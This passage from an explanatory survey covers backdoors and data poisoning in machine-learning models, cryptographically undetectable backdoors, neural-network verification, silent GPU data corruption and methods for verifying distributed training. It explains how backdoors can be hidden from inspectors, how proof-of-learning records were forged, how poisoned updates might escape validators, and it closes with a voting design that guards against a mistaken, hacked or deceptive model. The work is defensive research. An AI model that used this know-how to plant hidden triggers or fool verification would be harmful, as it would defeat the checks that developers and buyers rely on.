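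Proof of personhood would help most against attacks that depend on what share of users are malicious, because someone with a million fake accounts would be reduced to one. It would help less against backdoors, since one real person can write 250 documents. A developer would also have to limit how much text it accepts from each person. With a limit of ten documents, an attacker would need 25 accomplices or stolen identities, which is harder but still possible.

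Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that safe training requires cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. They add that a signature does not guarantee that the source is honest, because real people also have reasons to promote their own views and products. But if a developer discovers one poisoned document, signatures make it possible to find everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain the model.

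## From 2022: defects that no inspection of a model can find

Signed data protect a developer that trains its own model, but many organisations pay another company to train one and must trust the trainer as well as the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a buyer can learn by examining the finished model.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications the company has never seen. But a dishonest company could plant a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as a few cents' difference in the loan amount, and then sell applicants the changes they need. The accuracy check would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

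### What "undetectable" means

The backdoor comes with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can take an input and quickly compute a slightly altered one that gets the opposite answer. To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored model with one that an honest trainer would have made by the same method. Let *T* be a test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient *T* satisfies

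$$\left|P(T(\text{backdoored}) = 1) - P(T(\text{honest}) = 1)\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

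The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can access. A tester with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a customer of an online service. A tester with *white-box* access has the training data and the complete model, including all its weights (parameters). White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because someone who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

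### A trigger as hard to find as a forged signature

The black-box theorem applies to every kind of model and any training method. It shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects, provided that *one-way functions* exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. The assumption is mild because most of modern cryptography also depends on it.

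The idea comes from digital signatures. An input that triggers the backdoor is like a correctly signed message. The trainer holds the secret key and can turn any input into a trigger with a small change, but for anyone else, finding a trigger is as hard as forging a signature. If 256 bits of the input must be exactly right, a random input has them right about once in 10⁷⁷ tries, which is far rarer than a flight-software fault that takes three billion hours of testing to find.

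Even if the bank collected a thousand altered applications that triggered the backdoor, it could not make a new one, just as having a thousand signed letters doesn't enable anyone to sign another. If the bank can read the weights, it may notice that the model contains something unusual, but it still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

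The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. They apply to networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, so only the output layer learns from the data. A malicious trainer can use the data the client specified and follow this method in every respect except the random numbers, which the trainer replaces with numbers containing a secret pattern.

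The proof shows that any efficient program for detecting the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one type of network, the problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For networks of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the problem is *sparse PCA*, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

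These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature type, because anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that in the lattice-based version an outsider without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the trainer's. The theorem therefore proves that the backdoor is hidden, but not that it lets the trainer do anything an outsider can't.

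Bogdanov and colleagues prove both for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be fixed and random, and must compress *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Their backdoor works the opposite way to the bank's. The trainer can change an input substantially while barely changing the output, and could use this to hide a change that a safety system should react to.

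Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly detect this backdoor, because the weights of clean and backdoored networks follow almost the same distribution. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a test's alarm rates for the two kinds of network can differ by at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million numbers compressed into 100, this is about 0.01, so a test that raised an alarm for 5% of clean networks could do so for only about 6% of backdoored ones. Clean networks also give nearly identical outputs for some pairs of different inputs. The malicious trainer knows how to produce such pairs for the backdoored network, and nobody else can find one in a reasonable time if the lattice problems are hard.

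| Theorem | What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature type, 2022 | Answers to queries | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Lattice type, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Sparse type, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |
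| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | All weights and unlimited computing time | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and the other limits above | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

### Robustness tests and certificates

Small alterations to inputs can also change the answers of honestly trained models. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples* and have developed training methods that make models more robust to them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even if one of these methods stopped every small alteration from changing an answer, a malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in a model that appeared to have been trained with it. The model would pass every feasible robustness test, although any input could be slightly altered to change the model's answer.

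The white-box theorems also limit *certificates*, which are proofs that no alteration below a certain size changes an answer. A sound certifier never issues a false certificate, so it would reject any backdoored model in which a small alteration to any input can change the answer. If it regularly approved honest models, its verdicts would separate them from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out for any efficient method. For the training methods the theorems cover, no efficient certifier can therefore be both sound and useful against alterations as large as the backdoor needs.

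The theorem for the signature type does not guarantee that the defect is hidden from someone who reads the weights. A buyer could therefore protect themselves by refusing to use the model without a certificate. This works only for models that certifiers can handle.

### What the theorems do not prove

These results show that a malicious trainer could build such models, but they are not evidence that anyone has deployed one. The white-box theorems also do not cover large language models trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, which tells the inspector what a clean model looks like. Weights learned from data do not follow a known distribution.

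Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models that relies on *obfuscation*, a cryptographic way of making a program unreadable. They consider this extension far from practical, and its theorem requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs. They also mention newer constructions for ordinary image classifiers, which either rest on different assumptions or have only experimental support.

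Backdoors from poisoned data probably do not meet the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues expect known statistical methods to reveal traces of them, although a method that works in principle may still miss a particular backdoor.

A buyer cannot reliably remove a backdoor of the signature type by training the model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that further gradient descent does not change it. They leave open whether the white-box types can survive further training. A proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would help only if it also covered the random numbers the trainer used.

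### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 81, and makes three requests:

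1. 37 + 81, which gives 18.
2. 45 − 81, which gives 64.
3. 18 + 64, which gives 82, the correct sum.

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority result. After 101 repetitions, the chance of not getting a correct majority is about 1%. The method works even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong, because the user almost never requests that sum directly.

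The buyer of a model likewise queries it on random inputs instead of the input of interest. Each random input looks like ordinary data on its own, and the buyer calculates the wanted answer from the outputs. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs then has little influence on that answer. The buyer does not need access to the weights and does not have to trust the trainer.

The method works only for tasks where the answers to random inputs determine the answer to the chosen one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can correct answers one at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, it can produce a clean model. They also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that recognising a pedestrian or reading a scan has this kind of structure.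 Where a task is that simple, the buyer could also train a new model, so removing the defect is worthwhile only if it takes less work than training.

Their guarantee is that the corrected answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The answers are accurate on average, but any one of them may still be wrong.

*Randomised smoothing* needs less structure. It adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this blocks backdoors whose alterations are much smaller than the noise, if the task is smooth enough. More noise gives more protection but lowers accuracy, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger alterations. The 2024 paper adds that averaging does not help when a trainer targets a particular input by corrupting the model's answers for all the inputs around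 it.

### Why honest models are also hard to verify

Verification is difficult even if nobody has tampered with the model. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every unit, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may end up considering all of them.

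*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known efficient method always finds one if it exists. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of work.

A logic puzzle shows why. Suppose that switches *a*, *b* and *c* can each be 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a rule requires *a* or *b* to be on, or *c* to be off. The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if the switches break the rule and 0 if they satisfy it. With one such unit for each rule, the total output is 0 exactly when the switches satisfy every rule. (Extra units can exclude inputs such as 0.5.) A method that could always determine whether the output can reach 0 could therefore determine whether any set of such rules can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

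NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and many other cases are manageable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 networks made from logic puzzles with up to 100 on/off variables. The backdoor theorems need a stronger kind of difficulty, because a hidden pattern must be hard to find for almost every randomly chosen key.

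Some questions about programs cannot be answered by any algorithm, however long it runs. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will send a certain command. Someone could take any program that never sends the command, add the command at the end, and use the checker to find out whether the original program stops, which Turing proved cannot be done for every program.

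This *undecidability* applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. It does not apply to a fixed network that performs a set number of steps on a finite set of inputs, because a checker could in principle try every input. Questions about an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs can be undecidable, but a designer can avoid this by capping the agent's time and memory.

Trying every input is rarely practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model has to try every input. Verifiers that use the weights can avoid this by reasoning about many inputs at once.

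### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The best current tools calculate bounds on a network's output. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), with the requirement that its output stay above 0.35 whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, the first term is at least 0.4 and the second is at most 0.1, so the output is at least 0.3, which is not enough to prove the requirement. The tool then splits the range in two. From 0.4 to 0.5, the second term is 0, so the output is at least 0.4. From 0.5 to 0.6, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.1, so the output is again at least 0.4 and the requirement is met. A large network may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

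The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. A case counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each case | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
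| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

Verification has become much faster for small controllers. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every case with a limit of about two minutes per case. The proofs cover whole ranges of flight conditions, so they can rule out a backdoor that would break the checked rule within those ranges.

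The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network was also the largest in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Some of its cases change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result warrants caution because the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer test, had also removed most of the cases with counterexamples, which could have exposed a false proof.

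For image classifiers, each proof covers only small changes to one image, and many images have no proof. Ladner and colleagues report on a network trained to be easy to certify, which classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57.2% of images correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%.

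The verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples gave 955. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result when a value is close to a limit. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

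Language models are still too large to verify formally. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main formal methods work only on small networks so far, but predicts that they will become able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The competition's closest test used a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters to classify them, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a robot. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with proofs in 418 and counterexamples in 662. Each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not match any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, so an error in the language model could still lead to a wrong answer.

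## From 2021: checking the work of machines that train a model together

A defect in a finished model may be impossible to find, so some researchers check the calculations that produce the model instead. Those calculations can go wrong even without an attack. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described processor cores that occasionally compute a wrong result without any error signal. Google and Facebook each found a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines.

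Engineers call such errors *silent data corruption*. A processor that causes them is a Byzantine participant with no intent to deceive.

### How often processors corrupt training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so even very rare faults turn up. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and traces them to 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, one incident every week or two.

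Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The GPUs had passed stress tests before they went into service. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to be faulty, the tests took hours and detected faults in two.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. When they replayed the exact workload that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. To rule out a fault that rare with 95% confidence, a tester would need 300 million replays without an error. GPUs also wear out, so a single round of testing is not enough. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards.

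In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the effects on real hardware. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's length. The models' training losses stayed almost identical, but their parameters drifted apart.

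Despite this drift, models fine-tuned on the faulty machines usually did about as well as the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training examples had come in another order. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored zero on a reading test on which the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. Ma and colleagues had only 15 machines and trained on one at a time, so they could not measure how often this happens in a large cluster.

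The damage is also hard to diagnose. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that started from the same saved model. The loss jumped in at least six of them, at different steps, while others ran normally. Engineers tend to look for a software bug first, and may spend weeks searching.

### Why a repeated calculation needs no majority

An aggregation rule compares gradients that participants computed from different data, so an unusual gradient may still come from an honest participant. If two participants do the same calculation with the same data, parameters and random numbers, there is only one right answer. A checker who repeats the calculation can show that an answer is wrong even if every other participant supports it, so the limit of one half no longer applies. If nine of ten participants are Byzantine, no aggregation rule can help, but one honest checker could expose all nine.

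This works only if honest computers get exactly the same result, and often they do not. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A GPU splits long sums among many units, and the order of additions can change from run to run.

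Zheng and colleagues removed this variation by fixing the random numbers, the GPU programs and the order of communication. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Exact agreement is harder when strangers contribute different kinds of GPU.

The main methods differ in whom the user has to trust and how much extra computing they need:

| Method | What the user has to trust | Extra computation |
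|---|---|---|
| Participants repeat all the work and vote | More than half of them | At least twice the original work |
| Participants repeat all the work and a referee settles disputes | One participant and the referee | At least the original work again |
| A checker replays randomly chosen steps | The checker, whose choices the trainer must not be able to predict | Roughly the share of steps replayed |
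| The trainer supplies a zero-knowledge proof | A cryptographic assumption | Usually far more than the training itself |

### Duplicated work and cheaper substitutes

Meta finds faulty GPUs by comparing their results on the same calculation. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's system first replays a suspicious step. If the results differ, all the GPUs in the machine do the same calculation, and the system flags the one whose result differs from all the others. When run before machines enter service, the same check caught more than twice as many cases as the manufacturer's tool.

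Repeating every computation to check it would use at least half of a cluster's capacity. Lei and colleagues reduced this extra computation by using work that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. The system keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents.

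They also used checksums for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time. Suppose a GPU multiplies two small matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. A much shorter calculation gives the same totals. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of the result would add up to 42 and the totals would not match.

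Ma and colleagues had found that checksums could not detect corruption reliably. Lei and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the low-precision numbers used in training, whose rounding errors can hide a fault. Their checksums use the more precise totals that a GPU keeps internally. In tests with artificial faults, low-precision checksums reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. Their system reruns only suspicious calculations, mostly while a GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed production training by 0.86%. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU that the system had missed.

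Repeating only the calculations where errors do lasting harm takes even less computation. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at different points in small language models. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to did the most lasting damage, although they barely changed the loss at first. Repeating the calculation of those numbers and monitoring the rest added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead watch for abnormal parameter updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one.

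These shortcuts are designed to catch accidental errors. A malicious participant that controls its own machine can report a matching checksum for a false result, so training with strangers requires stronger checks.

### Settling a dispute by repeating one operation

*Verde* (2025) describes a method called *refereed delegation*, in which a referee with little computing power can settle a dispute about an entire training run:

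1. Two or more trainers run the same job. They record a *hash* of each intermediate state, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the state changes.
2. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result.
3. If the hashes differ, the referee looks for the first training step at which the trainers disagree, halving the range with each comparison.
4. The referee searches within that step for the first operation on which they disagree.
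5. The referee performs that one operation and rejects the trainer that got it wrong.

The search works because both trainers start from the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a first point where they disagree. For a run of 100,000 steps with 10,000 operations each, the referee needs about 17 comparisons to find the step and 14 to find the operation within it. An honest trainer wins every dispute, so one honest trainer is enough, however many dishonest ones there are.

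*Verde* includes a software library that makes the computation deterministic, so that honest results match. The trainers must also not collude or share a fault. If both rent machines in the same data centre, for example, a common-cause failure could make them agree on a wrong result, and the referee would not check it.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists *Verde* among methods that implicitly assume an honest majority. *Verde*'s dispute procedure needs only one honest trainer, but if the referee is a program on a blockchain, the user also has to trust whatever majority the blockchain relies on.

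Checkers also have to be paid, and because most results are correct, a checker can save money by approving everything without looking. Wang and colleagues address this problem for the answers of a trained model. They require each checker to submit randomly selected intermediate values, which it can supply only if it has done the work. The model generates its answer one token at a time, but a checker can process the whole answer in one pass, at a reported 1% of the original cost. The method requires a majority of all the checkers in the network to be honest.

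### Replaying a random sample

A checker can avoid repeating a whole training run by replaying a random sample of its steps. If it replays each step with probability *p*, and *k* steps are false, the probability of catching at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Checking 1% of steps | Checking 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
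| 300 | 95% | more than 99.9% |

If a cheat involves a large number *k* of false steps, the checker has to replay about 3/*k* of all the steps to have a 95% chance of catching it. If only one step is false, the checker has to replay 95% of them. Rare software faults are hard to find by testing for the same reason.

Random replay is therefore very good at catching skipped work but poor at catching sabotage. A trainer that skips a tenth of a 10,000-step run produces 1,000 false steps, and a 1% check misses all of them only about once in 23,000 runs. But a trainer could use one false step to replace the whole model with a backdoored version trained elsewhere, and a 1% check would miss that step 99 times in 100.

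A deposit can discourage cheating for profit, though a saboteur may be willing to lose the money. If a false step saves the trainer one dollar and the checker catches it 1% of the time, the trainer has to risk losing more than 99 dollars for cheating to lose money on average.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used replay to check who trained a model. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier selects some of the intervals between saved versions, repeats the training, and compares the results with the saved versions. Because the same training gives slightly different results on different hardware, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved one.

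This method is useful only if forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning* defines a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computation than the original training. Later in 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* reported such forgeries. The forger makes up intermediate models and then adjusts the data slightly, so that a training step appears to lead from each model to the next. This is possible because the check allows a margin of error.

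*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argued that one of the proposed forgeries was unlikely to work, but presented others that needed less computation and worked under more verification settings. Checking a random sample of steps won't catch a forgery if every forged step passes the test. Exact replay removes the margin of error, which is one reason researchers later put so much effort into making training deterministic.

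### Proving every step without revealing the data

All the methods so far require somebody to repeat at least part of the calculation, and that person needs the data. Hospitals cannot hand over their patients' scans for this purpose. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs:

1. The trainer publishes a *commitment* to the data and the starting parameters. This works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the contents but prevents the trainer from changing them later.
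2. The trainer turns the arithmetic of a training step into equations that only a correct calculation satisfies.
3. It produces a short proof that it knows numbers that fit both the equations and the commitments.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the step.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proofs for individual steps can then be combined into one certificate for the whole run. A dishonest trainer could forge the certificate only by breaking the underlying cryptography, so the user does not have to trust any participant to check the work honestly.

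The difficulty is the time it takes to make the proof. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep networks. Liu and Sharma (2026) report in *Training Witnesses* that it takes a little under one second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one update of a 72-billion-parameter model would take about two hours, and 110,000 updates would take 25 years unless many machines shared the work.

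Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because it can leave most of the model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) trained only a small set of added parameters. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. Checking the final certificate took less than a fifth of a second. To make the proof manageable, they replaced some of the arithmetic with approximations, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

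A trainer can also prove less than the full training run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes systems that prove only randomly selected steps, so the chance of catching a single false step is again 1%. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions a proof that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on the length of training, but a backdoored model could also reach the claimed score.

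### Covenant-72B: scoring updates from strangers

By 2026, strangers were training large models together over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval if they had enough hardware, generally at least eight high-end GPUs. Each participant trained its copy for 30 steps and then uploaded a compressed update. Instead of repeating this work, a validator judged the updates by their effects:

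1. It measured the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying a participant's update. It did this for only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them.
2. It compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. An update that helped more on the other data received a negative score, which discouraged participants from copying each other.
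3. It ran quick checks on everyone, for example that their copies of the model were up to date.
4. It selected the best-scoring participants, and the system averaged their updates after scaling them relative to their median length.

The scaling prevents one enormous update from ruining a round. Honest participants also worked on text from the same collection, so their updates probably differed much less than updates from hospitals with different patients would.

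The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Meta had trained it in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, and both are far behind the best models of 2026. Open participation can therefore produce a competent model, but the results are weak evidence of security, because a run that nobody seriously attacked would give the same scores.

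Lidin and colleagues report measurements but do not prove that the model is safe from Byzantine participants. Their method assumes that the validator is honest and that a harmful update will score badly on a small sample of text. A backdoor can violate the second assumption. With their settings, one update summarised training on about 11.8 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would make up less than 4% of those tokens, and might hardly change the loss on ordinary text.

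### SENTINEL: watching the signals between stages

If a model is too large for one participant's machines, the participants can divide its layers into *stages*. Each worker computes a few layers and passes the results, called *activations*, to the next stage. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. Aggregation rules do not protect these signals, because the next worker uses them directly instead of averaging them. A false signal also corrupts the output of every later stage, so honest workers may look faulty.

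Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. All signals pass through them:

1. During a warm-up period with only honest workers, the verifiers learn the running average of the signals at each stage and how much they normally vary.
2. They then compare each new signal with the running average, using several measures of distance.
3. If a signal is too far from the average, they flag the worker that sent it. They also tell later verifiers not to blame the workers that received it.
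4. They ban a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is more than 100 times the limit. A worker can clear one violation by behaving normally for 100 steps.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this with up to 176 workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. They tried more than 75 versions of their attacks, including one based on the small shifts used by Baruch and colleagues. The detection score, which penalises both missed attackers and false accusations, was consistently above 90%. The attacks that escaped detection were mostly weak and had little effect on the loss. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that undetected malicious workers have a negligible effect on whether training converges.

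The user has to trust the verifiers, the workers in the first and last stages, and everyone in the warm-up. Malicious workers must make up less than half of every stage, which is stricter than requiring that they make up less than half of all workers. If 176 workers formed 22 stages of eight, four malicious workers in one stage would be too many, although they would make up only 2.3% of the total.

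SENTINEL checks whether a signal looks normal, not whether the worker calculated it correctly. This makes it fast enough to stop an attack that would ruin training within a few steps, before a random replay is likely to catch it. But the tests used attacks meant to disrupt training, so the results are weak evidence that the verifiers would notice a backdoor.

### Training Witnesses: a record with random replays

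Liu and Sharma address a different problem, in which one developer trains a model and outsiders want to know whether it used the declared data and procedure. Their system keeps a signed record of every step:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting state and the training program.
2. At each step, the system records fingerprints of the data, the parameters before and after the step, and the internal state of the training method.
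3. A random number calculated from these entries decides whether to replay the step. The developer has already committed to the result, so it cannot cheat only on steps that will escape the check.
4. If the system selects the step, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. Anyone can later check the record and confirm that the published model belongs to it.

Taking an ordinary fingerprint of billions of parameters at every step would take too long, so Liu and Sharma first compress the parameters by projecting them onto a fixed set of directions. A change that does not affect this projection has to involve many parameters, so a small, targeted change between steps is difficult to hide.

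They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When it replayed 1% of steps, training on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When as much data was changed as earlier poisoning attacks had needed, the system detected the changes almost every time. These tests spread the changes evenly through training. If the same changes were all in one step, the system would have only about a 1% chance of catching them, according to the formula for random replay.

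Liu and Sharma prove that an honest record always passes and give an upper bound on the chance that false steps are accepted. The proof assumes that the hashes and signatures are secure and that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record. It also counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer cannot keep restarting until the random checks miss the cheating.

The program that signs the record runs on the developer's own computer. For the proof, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic method guarantees the program's integrity. For the speed measurements, they used a faster version whose security depends on hiding the program's code and keys. A developer who extracted the keys from that version could sign a false record. The proof and the figure of 1.19 therefore apply to different versions of the system.

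### Correct calculations on harmful data

A replay or a proof can show that a trainer followed the declared procedure, but not that the data were accurate. If a hospital labels 1,000 healthy scans as diseased and computes the gradient correctly, an honest checker will get the same gradient, and a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation will be valid. Akgül and colleagues therefore combine their proofs with a record of where the data came from, and call verification hollow without credible claims about the data. A mistake in the training program also goes undetected, because every honest checker reproduces it.

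Checking prevents a participant from sending an arbitrary vector, which leaves data poisoning as the main way to attack. This may not limit the attacker much, since Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that, for some simple models, false data can do the same damage as false gradients.

A verified record is still useful once someone has identified harmful data. Liu and Sharma's system lets an outsider check whether a particular text was in the training data, so a buyer could reject a model trained on a document known to be poisoned. But the buyer will not know to check for a document that nobody has recognised as harmful.

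## From 2024: groups of AI agents in which some members fail

If nobody can be sure that a finished model is free of defects, a designer can try not to depend on any single model, as deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*. Several models receive the same input and each proposes an action, as the redundant computers on an aircraft do. The system acts only if enough of them agree. The design uses 3*f* + 1 models to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so four models would protect against one that is mistaken, hacked or deceptive.

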